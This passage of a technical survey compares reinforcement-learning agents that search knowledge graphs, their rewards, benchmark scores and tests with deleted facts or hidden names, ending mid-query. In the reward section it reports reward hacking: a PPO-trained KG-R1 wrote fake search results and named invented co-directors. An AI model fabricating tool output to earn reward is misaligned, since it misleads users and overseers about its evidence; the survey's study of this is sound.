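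### KG-R1 and its four actions

*Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which its developers revised in 2026, describes an agent called KG-R1. It uses Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with only 3 billion parameters, and gives it four functions that each cover one hop:

- get_tail_relations lists the relations that lead out of an entity.
- get_head_relations lists the relations that lead into an entity.
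- get_tail_entities follows a relation forwards from an entity.
- get_head_entities follows a relation backwards from an entity.

At each turn, the model writes some reasoning and then either calls one function or answers. It has at most five turns. The developers' example asks for the capital of the US state whose largest city is Chicago, and a full walk looks like this:

| Turn | Action | Result |
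|---|---|---|
| 1 | get_tail_relations(Chicago) | a list that includes "located in state" |
| 2 | get_tail_entities(Chicago, located in state) | Illinois |
| 3 | get_head_relations(Illinois) | a list that includes "capital of" |
| 4 | get_head_entities(capital of, Illinois) | Springfield |
| 5 | answer | Springfield |

The fourth turn has to follow the relation backwards because the graph stores the fact as (Springfield, capital of, Illinois). A query for the entities that "capital of" leads to from Illinois would return an error message. The server also requires exact names, so a call with "Barack Obamaa" fails.

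The developers prove that the four functions can trace any path of n hops in at most n + 1 calls, not counting the calls that list relations. An agent that doesn't know the relation names needs two calls per hop, so a three-hop path takes six calls, too many for five turns.

This matters less in the tests than it would in real use, because the developers cut out a small graph for each question beforehand, keeping what lay within two hops of the topic entities and the correct answers. A live system couldn't prepare its graph this way, since it wouldn't know the answers in advance.

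### How the rewards share out credit

KG-R1 earns a small reward at every turn and a larger one at the end. The reward for turn *t* is

*rₜ* = 0.5 × *format* + 0.5 × *query* + 0.5 × *answer format*.

The format term is 1 if the turn contains both reasoning and a well-formed action. The query term is 1 if the call is valid and returns something. The answer format term applies only to the last turn and checks that the answer has the required form. The final reward is

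*R* = *correct* + *retrieved*,

where *correct* is 1 for a right answer and *retrieved* is 1 if a right answer appeared anywhere in the search results. A model that answers "Springfield" from memory therefore earns 1, and one that also finds it in the graph earns 2. (The appendix uses F1 for the first term, which would give partial credit for incomplete lists.)

The return for each turn combines the two rewards, with λ setting the weight of the final one:

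*Gₜ* = *rₜ* + λ*R*.

During training, the model makes 16 attempts at each question. The program pools all the turns from all the attempts and compares each turn with the average:

*Aₜ* = (*Gₜ* − average of *G*) / standard deviation of *G*.

*Aₜ* is called the advantage. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), makes the text of turns with a positive advantage more likely and that of turns with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits how much one update can change the model.

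An invented example with λ = 1 and two attempts shows the effect. In one attempt, the model follows the five turns in the table above. In the other, it finds Illinois, calls get_tail_entities(Illinois, capital of), gets an error, lists Illinois's outgoing relations, and answers "Chicago".

| Turns | *rₜ* | *R* | *Gₜ* | *Aₜ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five turns of the successful attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | +0.99 |
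| The four valid turns of the failed attempt | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.90 |
| The call in the wrong direction | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.37 |

Both attempts start with the same two calls, which get +0.99 in one attempt and −0.90 in the other. These values nearly cancel out, and the wrong call gets the strongest push downwards. The per-turn reward is the same for any valid call that returns something, so the method learns which edges are useful only from how attempts end.

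In separate tests, removing the per-turn rewards lowered accuracy by more than 13 points on both WebQSP and CWQ. Giving all the turns of an attempt the same advantage lowered it by only 3.3 points on WebQSP and 1.3 on CWQ.

Another version, also without per-turn rewards, replaced GRPO with PPO (proximal policy optimization), in which a second network estimates the value of each step. Accuracy dropped to 59.6% on WebQSP and 35.7% on CWQ, partly because the model learned to write fake search results. Asked who directed *Inception*, it invented a result that listed Christopher Nolan with Barack Obama and Elon Musk, then named them as co-directors. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the reward without doing the task.

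### KG-R1's accuracy, tokens and transfer

The developers compared KG-R1 with four other systems, which they ran with larger Qwen models. ReKnoS, which this report has not covered so far, is an agent that chooses among groups of similar relations. The token counts are averages per question on CWQ:

| System | Parameters | WebQSP | CWQ | Tokens read and written | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
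| KG-R1 | 3 billion | 82.8 | 65.3 | 3,206 | 311 |
| Think-on-Graph | 7 billion | 65.0 | 32.3 | 8,397 | 1,359 |
| Think-on-Graph | 235 billion | 75.7 | 39.8 | 5,389 | 803 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 235 billion | 79.1 | 44.7 | 10,177 | 549 |
| Reasoning on Graphs (one-shot) | 235 billion | 81.7 | 48.9 | 1,218 | 252 |
| ReKnoS | 235 billion | 84.7 | 65.6 | 2,678 | 684 |

KG-R1 roughly matches the best agent in the table with a model almost 80 times smaller. It writes less text than the other agents, though it reads and writes slightly more in total than ReKnoS. It beats one-shot retrieval by 1 point on WebQSP and 16 on CWQ, but the table's CWQ score for Reasoning on Graphs is well below the 62.6% that other papers list. The table also lacks an untrained Qwen2.5-3B with the same four functions, so we can't tell how much of KG-R1's score comes from training.

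KG-R1 answered 65.3% of the CWQ questions correctly, but its search results contained a correct answer for only 52.1%. It therefore answered at least 13% of the questions from knowledge outside the graph.

The pre-cut graphs seem to have helped KG-R1 less than one might expect. In *GraphWalker*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the released KG-R1 model on the whole of Freebase, where it scored 82.1% on WebQSP and 66.8% on CWQ. They say KG-R1 scored lower than their own system because it relies on small graphs, but its accuracy hardly changed on the full graph. Their setup may have made the search easier, because it includes a program that shortens long lists of relations.

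The developers' other main claim is that KG-R1 works on new graphs without further training. They took the model trained on WebQSP, swapped the graph behind the four functions, and tested it on four more question sets:

| System | SimpleQuestions (Freebase) | GrailQA (Freebase) | T-REx (Wikidata) | QALD-10 (Wikidata) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG-R1, 3 billion parameters | 69.2 | 68.6 | 83.4 | 42.0 |
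| Plan-on-Graph, 235 billion | 67.9 | 77.9 | 78.8 | 52.6 |
| Think-on-Graph, 235 billion | 41.3 | 53.2 | 77.0 | 57.8 |

KG-R1 has the highest average in the paper, 77.5%, against 76.0% for Plan-on-Graph with the largest model. But that average weights every question equally, and 5,000 of the 7,333 questions come from T-REx. If the four question sets are weighted equally, Plan-on-Graph leads by 69.3% to 65.8%. Two of the sets also use Freebase, the graph KG-R1 was trained on. On Wikidata, KG-R1 did well on T-REx, whose questions ask for one property of one entity, and poorly on QALD-10, whose harder questions were written by experts. Still, its results are close to those of Plan-on-Graph with a 7-billion-parameter model, which averages 64.5% with the same weighting.

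### Making practice questions from the graph

Question sets such as CWQ give answers but no example searches. GraphWalker (a different system from GraphWalk) creates such examples with random walks:

1. A program collects the entities and relations in CWQ's training queries. It starts at one of the entities and follows random edges with those relations for two to five hops, or makes two walks that end at the same entity.
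2. A language model writes a question that fits the path without seeing the names of the entities in the middle. One path runs from the BYU Cougars men's basketball team through its location to the Mountain Time Zone. The question is which time zone the team is in.
3. The program replays the walk on the whole of Freebase and records what an agent would see at each step.
4. GPT-4o-mini writes the reasoning that leads from each result to the next call.

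The model first learns to imitate about 15,000 of these searches. It then imitates 6,000 searches in which GPT-4o-mini answered real CWQ training questions, including some where it followed a wrong path and recovered. Xu and colleagues report that producing both sets cost about $215 in total. The last stage is reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 for anything else.

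Xu and colleagues also ran untrained models with the same tools on the same graph, which makes this the clearest evidence that training improves an agent:

| Model | CWQ | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 40.7 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, untrained | 63.4 | 79.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, untrained | 69.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 70.9 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 79.6 | 91.5 |

The order of the training data matters. When Xu and colleagues mixed the random walks and the worked examples into one stage, the 7B model scored 70.2% on CWQ, about the same as with no imitation stage at all (70.6%). After reinforcement learning, the agent made more tool calls and took more turns, so it didn't become more accurate by finding shortcuts. Xu and colleagues trained the model only on CWQ and present its WebQSP score as evidence of transfer, but CWQ's training set contains variants of more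 than half of the WebQSP test questions.

*GraphScout* (Ying, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger model, DeepSeek-Chat, to write training questions for a smaller one. DeepSeek-Chat starts at a random node and is told what kind of question to write, such as a hard one with a numerical answer. It then explores the graph until it can write a question, an answer and a list of the nodes that support it. The small model trains on these questions with two tools. One finds nodes by meaning, and the other runs Python code that can query the graph, so a single call can cross several hops or count a thousand neighbors.

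Ying and colleagues tested GraphScout on the questions that Jin and colleagues wrote for Graph Chain-of-Thought. With Qwen3-4B, it answered 81.9% of the healthcare questions correctly, compared with 21.1% before training and 53.0% for the best competing method, an agent that used the much larger Qwen-Max. In the other four subject areas, it beat the best competing method by only 1 to 7 percentage points. The comparison doesn't include a large model with GraphScout's tools, so the tools may explain part of the lead.

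In one ablation, the trained system scored only 10.7% on healthcare without the code tool, because searching for nodes doesn't let it follow edges. A second ablation replaced the questions from exploration with ones that a model wrote after reading randomly sampled parts of the graph, and the score fell to 67.8%. GraphWalker also uses random walks, but it turns them into step-by-step searches for the model to imitate, so this result isn't evidence against its method.

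### Easy questions first

Bai, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *GraphDancer*, keep the existing questions but change the order in which the model trains on them. They sort the questions by the operation needed to answer them. Easy questions need one look-up, such as finding a paper's authors. Medium questions combine conditions, and hard ones rank or count candidates, for example to find where two researchers published together most often. Training begins with mostly easy questions and moves towards hard ones, but always includes some of each kind.

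Training used 749 questions about academic and biomedical graphs, and testing used 834 others, most of them about online shopping, literature and law. Qwen3-14B averaged 56.0 on Rouge-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer, compared with 48.5 without this training. The training order accounts for part of the gain. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.0 with the scheduled order, 42.1 with a random order, and 40.5 with the schedule reversed.

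Bai and colleagues used PPO, the algorithm that failed for KG-R1, and found no consistent benefit from GRPO. PPO therefore does not always lead to the trouble KG-R1 had with fake search results.

### Rewards for the route

Whether the final answer is correct gives little information about a ten-step search, so several systems also reward the search path. GraphScout adds a bonus for each supporting node the search reaches, but only if the answer is poor, so that a good path can't earn more reward than a good answer. Removing the bonus lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

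Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore-on-Graph*, add the share of the correct path that appears in the model's reasoning:

*R* is the F1 score of the answer plus α times the fraction of the correct path's triples that appear in the reasoning.

To find the correct paths, a program searches for connections between the topic entities and the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejects those that don't fit the question. The path reward raised the share of questions with a correct answer by 1.1 percentage points on CWQ and 2.6 on WebQSP. It also shortened the reasoning on CWQ by about a quarter. The reward's check is crude because it only looks for the subject, relation and object somewhere in the text, so a model could pass by mentioning all three without connecting them.

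GAPD goes furthest and uses the correct actions themselves. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *GAPD*, start from benchmarks that include a formal query for each question, which a program can convert into a series of correct actions. The agent still explores on its own during training. After each step, the program compares the set of entities the agent has reached, *E*(*s*), with the set at each point *u* of the correct series:

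similarity = |*E*(*s*) ∩ *E*(*u*)| / |*E*(*s*) ∪ *E*(*u*)|.

The best match identifies the correct next action. The program adds this action to the prompt as a hint and has the same model score the words the agent wrote. Words that become more likely with the hint get a bonus, and those that become less likely get a penalty. If the agent's action led to the same entities as the correct one, the program gives no bonus or penalty, so the agent can still use other routes.

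With Llama 3.1 (8B), GAPD reached an F1 of 86.1% on WebQSP and 89.5% on GrailQA. KBQA-R1, a 2025 agent that uses correct actions to prepare the model for reinforcement learning but not during it, reached 83.4% and 86.1% with the same model.

These additions mostly raise scores by 1 to 4 points. KG-R1's reward for retrieving the answer also adds 4.0 points on WebQSP and 2.7 on CWQ. The difference between training and not training is much larger, with GraphWalker gaining 39 points on CWQ from training.

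### Trained agents against one-shot retrieval

In an appendix, Sun, Xie and colleagues compare these agents with one-shot systems on WebQSP. The one-shot systems score between 70.6% and 78.2% F1, while KBQA-R1 scores about 5 points higher than the best of them and GAPD about 8 points higher.

This comparison is only suggestive, because the systems differ in more than how they retrieve. KBQA-R1 and GAPD learned from the formal queries that WebQSP's annotators wrote, whereas a one-shot retriever such as SubgraphRAG learns from shortest paths, which can be misleading. The two agents also build a formal query as they explore, so the database returns the complete list of answers, which helps their F1 scores. In a one-shot system, the reader model has to write out the list itself. Some of the lead may also come from learning the annotators' habits, since about half of a sample of WebQSP's answers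 had a serious fault.

Exploring without training for it seems not to be enough. When Sun, Xie and colleagues gave KBQA-R1's tools to four strong models without further training, WebQSP scores ranged from 64.5% for GLM-5 to 76.7% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. All four scored below the best one-shot system, so the trained agents' lead depends on their training.

Explore-on-Graph allows a different comparison because, despite its name, it does not explore in the sense that separates exploration from one-shot retrieval. Its prompt contains a whole subgraph as text, and the model reasons over it without calling any tools. Yan and colleagues therefore trained a reader, not a walker. They used the same two base models as Xu and colleagues, whose GraphWalker does search step by step. The scores are F1:

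| Base model | CWQ, trained reader | CWQ, trained walker | WebQSP, trained reader | WebQSP, trained walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8 | 74.2 | 78.1 | 88.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 77.9 | 69.6 | 81.3 | 84.5 |

On CWQ, where exploration should help most, the reader ties the walker with one base model and beats it by 8 points with the other. The walker wins on WebQSP, where most paths are short. The reader has the advantage of working from a small graph, while the walker searches all of Freebase. Their training examples also came from different models. Even so, training clearly helps a model that reads a fixed set of facts, too. With Llama 3.1 (8B), reinforcement learning raised the share of CWQ questions for which the reader gave a correct answer from 70.5% to 86.6%.

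### Better edges, familiar names or better answers

Training can raise an agent's score by teaching it to choose better edges, which improves its exploration. It can also raise the score without improving exploration, for example by making the agent familiar with the names of the graph's relations or better at turning what it finds into an answer of the expected form.

Bai and colleagues provide the best evidence on answers. For each question, they checked whether the correct answer appeared in anything the search returned, and how often the model then gave that answer:

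| | Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | Qwen2.5-3B, trained | Qwen3-14B, untrained | Qwen3-14B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the answer | 47.1% | 53.4% | 60.3% | 63.9% |
| Model was correct when it did | 61.6% | 70.1% | 70.0% | 74.7% |
| Both | 29.0% | 37.4% | 42.2% | 47.7% |

The bottom row is the product of the other two. For both models, about half of its increase comes from finding the answer more often and half from using it better. Choosing better edges doesn't account for all of the improvement in finding answers, because some untrained searches fail on technical errors. In one example, a 3B model trained in random order tried to look up a phone battery's neighbors by product name, but the function requires an identification number. The model got an error and stopped searching. The model trained on the schedule looked up the number first and reached the right price in three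 calls.

Such errors are common, but fixing them doesn't always lead to a correct answer. The untrained 3B model ended 229 of the 834 test questions with an invalid format or call. That number was 179 after training in random order and 46 after training on the schedule. Compared with random order, the schedule had 133 fewer invalid endings but only 25 more correct answers.

In one example from GraphWalker, the model found the correct answer but didn't give it. The question was where the winner of the 1946 World Series has its home stadium. After training only on random walks, the model found the St. Louis Cardinals, then Busch Stadium, and made another call to confirm it, but answered "St. Louis Cardinals". After all three stages of training, it answered "Busch Stadium".

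Familiarity with relation names should help most on questions like those in training, which GrailQA separates from the less familiar ones. Sun, Xie and colleagues report F1 for each group:

| Agent | Familiar combinations | New combinations | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, untrained | 68.6 | 68.8 | 81.9 |
| KBQA-R1 | 91.5 | 82.5 | 85.2 |
| GAPD | 93.8 | 87.0 | 88.7 |

GAPD's lead over the untrained model, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, shrinks from 25 points to 18 and then to 7. Much of what training adds on GrailQA therefore seems to be knowledge of Freebase and of how GrailQA's questions use it. An untrained Llama 3.1 (8B) would have been a better baseline, since Claude 4.6 Sonnet is a much stronger model.

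GraphDancer shows a similar decline in gains when a language model judges the answers, which makes their exact wording less important. Training Qwen3-14B raised the share of correct answers by 12 percentage points on new questions about the academic and biomedical graphs, and by an average of 4 points on the shopping, literature and law graphs, which the model had not seen.

Familiarity with one graph can also mislead an agent on another. In one T-REx test, KG-R1 had to identify what kind of thing "Solberg" is, using a copy of Wikidata that shows relations only as codes. It read P282, the code for a writing system, as the Freebase relation "type.object.name". It concluded that Solberg was a person's name and put "Latin script" first in its list of answers.

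The effect of choosing better edges is hardest to isolate. KG-R1 comes closest by removing the reward for retrieving the answer while keeping the rewards for valid calls and correct answers. Without that reward, the share of searches that reached a correct answer fell from 77.5% to 65.4% on WebQSP and from 52.1% to 45.0% on CWQ. Accuracy fell about a third as much, by 4.0 and 2.7 points, presumably because the model could answer many of the affected questions from memory.

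## Tests with missing facts, unfamiliar entities and hidden names

El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, tested GPT-5.5 on CWQ with and without a graph. It answered 74.0% of the questions correctly from memory and 78.0% when it explored Freebase with Think-on-Graph. It must therefore have answered at least 52% correctly both times, so at least two thirds of the questions it got right with the graph were ones it also got right from memory.

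Accuracy alone hides this, because it merges cases that matter differently to anyone who relies on the answer. Three things can happen with the question about the majority party in Canberra's country:

- The agent finds Albanese and his party in the graph, and the answer follows from the path.
- The agent finds Albanese and adds the party from memory. The answer is right, but the path doesn't support it.
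- The agent finds too little and doesn't know the party either. It should decline to answer, but declining scores zero, while a lucky guess scores one.

To tell these cases apart, researchers limit one possible source of the answer. Some delete facts from the graph, while others make the model's memory less useful by choosing obscure entities or hiding names.

### Deleting the facts a question needs

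The usual procedure for removing facts comes from Xu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Generate-on-Graph*. They took 1,000 questions each from CWQ and WebQSP and ran the reference queries to collect the triples on the correct paths. They then deleted each of these triples with a probability of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, along with any other edge between the same two entities. A question that needs two triples has a 36% chance of keeping both at the 40% level and a 4% chance at the 80% level. Questions with several answers have more paths, so they are more likely to stay answerable.

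The table shows Hits@1 on the complete graph and at the 40% level:

| System | CWQ, complete | CWQ, 40% deleted | WebQSP, complete | WebQSP, 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph, ChatGPT | 47.2 | 37.9 | 76.9 | 63.4 |
| Think-on-Graph, GPT-4 | 71.0 | 56.1 | 80.3 | 71.8 |
| Reasoning on Graphs (one-shot, trained) | 66.1 | 54.2 | 88.6 | 78.2 |
| ChatKBQA (writes one query, trained) | 76.5 | 39.3 | 78.1 | 49.5 |

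Exploring the graph step by step gave no special protection against missing facts. Think-on-Graph lost 8.5 to 15 points, and the one-shot system lost 10 to 12. ChatKBQA lost the most, about 29 points on WebQSP and 37 on CWQ, because a correct query returns nothing if one of its triples is missing.

With 80% of the triples deleted, Think-on-Graph scored 31.4% on CWQ, below the 38.8% that ChatGPT scored from memory. Think-on-Graph also falls back on memory, so it should do no worse with an incomplete graph than with none. The model probably accepted irrelevant paths as sufficient, as it did when BM25 chose the edges. Part of the gap may also come from differences in evaluation. The 38.8% is identical to the figure that Sun and colleagues published, so it probably comes from a different sample of questions and a more lenient check of the answers.

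El Khatib and Difallah's test is more informative, because they ran newer models with and without the graph themselves. They used the same deletion procedure:

| Model and benchmark | No graph | Think-on-Graph, complete | Think-on-Graph, 40% deleted | Explore-over-Graph, 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, CWQ | 74.0 | 78.0 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.5, WebQSP | 79.1 | 86.2 | 78.6 | 83.8 |
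| Claude Opus 4.8, CWQ | 62.8 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 68.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, WebQSP | 80.7 | 85.8 | 78.6 | 85.4 |

In three of the four rows, exploring the damaged graph with Think-on-Graph was no better than not exploring it. Only Claude Opus 4.8 on CWQ still improved, by 5.4 points.

*Debate over Mixed-knowledge* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) criticizes random deletion for missing how irregular the gaps in real graphs are, and instead builds a question set from real updates to knowledge. Real gaps also tend to concentrate on little-known entities, which language models remember least about. Deleting facts about famous people and places therefore probably makes a model's memory look like a better substitute for missing facts than it would be in practice.

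### Gaps near the answer

The position of a missing fact matters as well as the number of missing facts. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, used 1,050 of the questions that Zhang and colleagues wrote from Wikidata. Each question comes with a small graph of supporting facts. They removed up to 30% of its edges, either at random or starting with those closest to the answer. The table gives the F1 that remained when every system used Qwen2.5-7B:

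| System | Complete | Random edges removed | Edges near the answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | 79.5 | 72.5 | 68.1 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 79.9 | 73.1 | 68.3 |
| Generate-on-Graph | 81.7 | 69.6 | 61.9 |
| Whole graph in one prompt | 85.3 | 74.2 | 64.0 |

When all the facts were present, reading the whole graph in one prompt scored higher than every agent. When the edges near the answer were removed, Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph scored about 4 points higher than the single prompt. This is one of the few results in which exploration handles missing facts better than reading the graph all at once. But Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, still scored 73.0 when it read the incomplete graph in one prompt, so using a stronger model made up for more of the loss than exploration did.

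A third kind of damage removed edges around the entities named in the question, except those that touch the answer. An agent that depends on its walk should do worse after this, because the walk starts at those entities, but the three agents lost only 2.3 to 3.9 points. Some of the removed edges may have been irrelevant. Where they did matter, the agents often reached the answer from another part of the small graph or from memory. A run without a graph would help to settle this, but the comparison does not include one.

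### Facts that the graph only implies

If the deleted fact can't be recovered from the rest of the graph, a lower score may just mean that the question has become unanswerable. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces BRINK, a benchmark in which the direct fact is missing but other facts imply it. One question asks which series the Lumia 610 phone belongs to. The graph no longer states this directly, but it shows that the Lumia 620 follows the 610 and belongs to the Nokia Rise series.

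A program finds such implications by searching the complete graph for rules whose conclusion holds in at least 30% of the cases where their conditions do. Some "implied" answers are therefore closer to guesses. In one example, person 139 is the father of person 14, and person 205 is an uncle of person 14. The rule concludes that 205 is 139's brother, but an uncle can also be the mother's brother. A careful agent might reasonably decline to answer, and BRINK would mark it wrong for doing so.

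On the Wikidata part of BRINK, El Khatib and Difallah report F1 scores of 78 and 79 for Reasoning on Graphs and GNN-RAG, two trained one-shot systems, with the complete graph, and between 62 and 68 without the direct facts. Three training-free agents using ChatGPT (Think-on-Graph, Plan-on-Graph and StructGPT) scored between 64 and 81 on the complete graph but only 32 to 40 without the direct facts. Training mattered more here than the agents' freedom to take any edge, which might have been expected to help them find detours. This is probably because a system can learn which detours tend to work from the benchmark's 27,720 training questions.

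The agents' design also matters. In *GR-Agent*, the same team (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gave an untrained model a tool that lists every chain of relations within a chosen number of hops. The list gives the model possible routes, such as "parent, then son" for finding a brother, before it chooses an edge. GR-Agent beat the other training-free systems and came close to the trained ones.

Zhou and colleagues also refine the scoring of such questions. For example, Person 139 has four brothers, and the graph lacks the direct fact for only one of them, so a system that names any of the other three gets a hit without inferring anything. Their hard hits rate is the share of correctly answered questions for which the system's answers include the one whose fact is missing.

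### When the model fills the gap

Generate-on-Graph lets the agent write missing facts itself. In the main example, the question asks for the time zone of the place where Apple has its headquarters, and the graph lacks Cupertino's time zone. The agent goes through four steps:

1. It searches from Apple and finds Cupertino.
2. It searches from Cupertino and finds that the city is in California and borders Palo Alto.
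3. It writes the missing triple several times, with these nearby facts in the prompt.
4. It checks its own proposals, keeps the likeliest and treats it as a search result.

This step raised the system's scores only slightly. With Qwen1.5-72B on CWQ, turning it off lowered the score from 50.6% to 48.6% when 40% of the needed facts were missing, and by 0.6 points on the complete graph. Most of Generate-on-Graph's lead over Think-on-Graph must therefore come from how it explores. Xu and colleagues found that Generate-on-Graph's most common real error was accepting an answer as meeting every condition when the collected evidence didn't support it. In Wang and colleagues' test, Generate-on-Graph lost more than the other two agents when facts were missing.

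Explore-over-Graph tries to fill gaps from patterns in the graph instead of the language model's memory. It first counts which relations are common for each type of entity, so a person with no recorded spouse still gets "spouse" as an option. A separate program, trained on the incomplete graph, then ranks the entities most likely to complete the relation, and the language model picks from that list. On WebQSP with ChatGPT and 40% of the needed facts missing, removing the ranking program lowered the score from 77.6% to 62.0%.

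El Khatib and Difallah argue that these gains don't come mainly from facts the model memorized, but their results support this only in part. With 40% of the facts missing, the correct entity ranked 15th on average, so the system must use something besides the ranking to pick it out, quite possibly the model's memory. On CWQ, the system scored only 1.9 points more than GPT-5.5 did without a graph.

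A repaired path also differs from one made only of recorded facts, because a predicted link is a guess even when it is correct. El Khatib and Difallah count an answer as grounded in the graph if a retrieved chain backs it, even if that chain includes predicted links. By this measure, Explore-over-Graph's answers stay grounded more often than Plan-on-Graph's as more facts go missing.

*When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) measures correctness and textual support separately. Systems use Wikipedia text to complete graphs from which Xu and colleagues' procedure has deleted facts. An added edge counts as correct if it matches a deleted fact, and as supported if a passage in the text strictly implies it. An edge can be correct but unsupported, which leaves users with no source to check.

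### Obscure entities

A model may still remember facts that have been deleted from the graph. CoLoTa, a set of 200 true-or-false questions, instead uses entities that a model is unlikely to know much about. It adapts existing common-sense questions by replacing their well-known entities with obscure ones. Answering the questions requires facts from a knowledge graph and some everyday reasoning, such as comparing two dates.

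Klein and Ohnemus (2025), in *ARK-V1*, tested an untrained agent on these questions. (ARK-V1 is unrelated to ARK, the agent with a global search tool.) It repeats four steps:

1. The model names an entity to start from, and a program checks that edges lead out of it.
2. The program lists the outgoing relations, and the model picks one or goes back to choose another entity.
3. The program fetches the matching triples. The model selects the useful ones, writes down what follows from them and decides whether to continue.
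4. The agent replaces the conversation with a summary of its steps so far.

The final answer can be true, false or none, so the agent can decline. Converting the percentages into numbers of questions shows how differently the models behaved:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97 | 21 | 82 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83 | 10 | 107 |
| Qwen3-30B | 148 | 11 | 41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 137 | 6 | 57 |
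| GPT-5 Mini | 146 | 8 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 147 | 6 | 47 |
| o1, no graph | about 126 | about 68 | 6 |

OpenAI's o1 hardly ever declined to answer. It was right on 65% of the questions it answered, not far above the 50% expected from guessing at random. Klein and Ohnemus also list o1 as right on 67% of all the questions, which is impossible because that share can't be higher than the share for the questions it answered. Gemini 2.5 Flash, exploring the graph, was right on 96% of the questions it answered. If it had guessed at random on the rest, it would have got about 85% of all the questions right.

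This is good evidence that an agent's answers can depend on the graph when memory is of little help. It is weaker evidence of how much the graph adds, because Klein and Ohnemus didn't run any of the agent's models without the graph.

Every question has an answer, so the agent loses a point each time it refuses, but many refusals were reasonable. One question was whether Maria de Ventadorn, who lived in the 12th century, could have spoken to someone 100 miles away. GPT-5 Mini declined to answer because the graph has nothing on long-distance communication. The expected answer is false, since there were no telephones. Two other models answered true because she could have sent a messenger.

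Models can also rely too much on the graph. Another question was whether the name of the city where Francesco Renzi was born is also a person's name. Most of the models failed because the relevant part of the graph doesn't show that Florence is also a first name, though any of them would have learned this in training.

The walks also varied from run to run. Klein and Ohnemus put each question to the three smallest Qwen3 models 30 times and scored the consistency of the answers from 0 (evenly spread) to 1 (always the same). Qwen3-30B averaged 0.65, about the score for a question on which 26 of 30 runs agree. An agent can therefore produce reasonable-looking paths to different answers when asked the same question again.

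### Hidden names

Replacing names with meaningless labels removes most of what a model could remember about an entity while leaving the graph unchanged. In some of BRINK's tests, a random number replaces each entity's name, so a question reads "Who is 139's brother?" Scores rose substantially when Zhou and colleagues restored the real names, which they take as a sign that the systems rely heavily on memorized facts. But names also help in a legitimate way, because a name like "New York" shows that the entity is a place, which makes it easier to choose the right edge even for a model that remembers nothing else about it.

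Ctrl-G also hides names from its remote model, but does so to keep a private graph secret. When Tan and colleagues raised the anonymized share of the remote model's view from 0% to 100%, accuracy on CWQ fell from 67.5% to 59.2%. On GrailQA, it peaked at 87.6% with 30% anonymized and then fell to 78.5%.

When Tan and colleagues replaced only the entities' names on CWQ, accuracy stayed close to that with the original text. Merging similar relations into groups lowered accuracy more, because the planner could no longer tell some paths apart. An agent can therefore plan a search without knowing the entities' names, as long as it can read the relations. Its answers may still come partly from the local model's memory, because that model sees the real names.

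Hiding entities' names doesn't fully prevent a program from recognizing them. By comparing patterns of connections with a public graph, a program identified 41.3% of the entities it targeted on CWQ when only their names were hidden. Ctrl-G also changes the graph's structure, which lowered this to 12.8%.

### Facts that disagree

Planting a false fact in the graph would be the most direct test of whether an agent follows it. If someone replaced Albanese with another politician in the Canberra example, an agent that follows the graph would name that politician's party, while one that answers from memory would still answer Labor. None of the experiments in this section planted a false fact, but one of the CoLoTa questions contains a conflict by accident.

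One test question is whether any work by the Iranian writer Mahmoud Dowlatabadi is in the same genre as *The Makioka Sisters*, which is a novel. The graph lists his novel *Kelidar* as a notable work, but it also has a triple that gives Dowlatabadi's own genre as short story. Of the eight models Klein and Ohnemus tried, four stopped at that triple and answered false. Three read it but continued until they found *Kelidar*, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went directly to *Kelidar*.

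All four wrong answers are based on a real triple. Checking that each answer follows from the retrieved path would not catch these errors, because the mistake was to stop searching too early.

### What a recorded path proves

Sun and colleagues present traceability as an advantage of Think-on-Graph, because a user can see which triples led to an answer and correct any that are wrong. A recorded path shows what the agent looked at, which a model answering from memory cannot show. But these tests show that the answer may not depend on that path, and some systems add facts to it that did not come from the graph. In Blum and colleagues' theory, recalling part of a path from memory is even the efficient way to search.

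Some safeguards are easy to add. A program can check that the answer appears in the cited facts, as the agent in *Delegate or Pay* does, although an answer can appear there without meeting the question's conditions. A system can also label each edge as retrieved, predicted or written by the model, so that users know which edges have a source. Developers can count refusals separately from wrong answers, as Klein and Ohnemus do, or use a scale that penalizes a wrong answer more than a missing one, as SubgraphRAG's developers did.

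To show that an answer depends on the path, the developer has to delete the cited triples and ask again. The path mattered if the agent changes its answer or declines to give one, and it probably wasn't needed if the agent repeats its answer with no new evidence. Because each question has to be run twice, this test suits an audit of a sample better than everyday use.

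## Exploring in order to write a database query

Some agents explore a knowledge graph only to learn how it stores its facts. They look up the identifiers of the entities and relations that a question involves, write a SPARQL query with them, and run the query to get the answer. A walking agent instead finds the answer by reading the facts along its route.

### The governor of Ohio at the end of 2011

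Walter and Bast (2025), in *GRASP*, explain the task with the question of who was governor of Ohio by the end of 2011. A Wikidata query along these lines answers it:

```
SELECT ?person WHERE {
  ?person p:P39 ?term .
  ?term ps:P39 wd:Q17989863 .
  ?term pq:P580 ?start .
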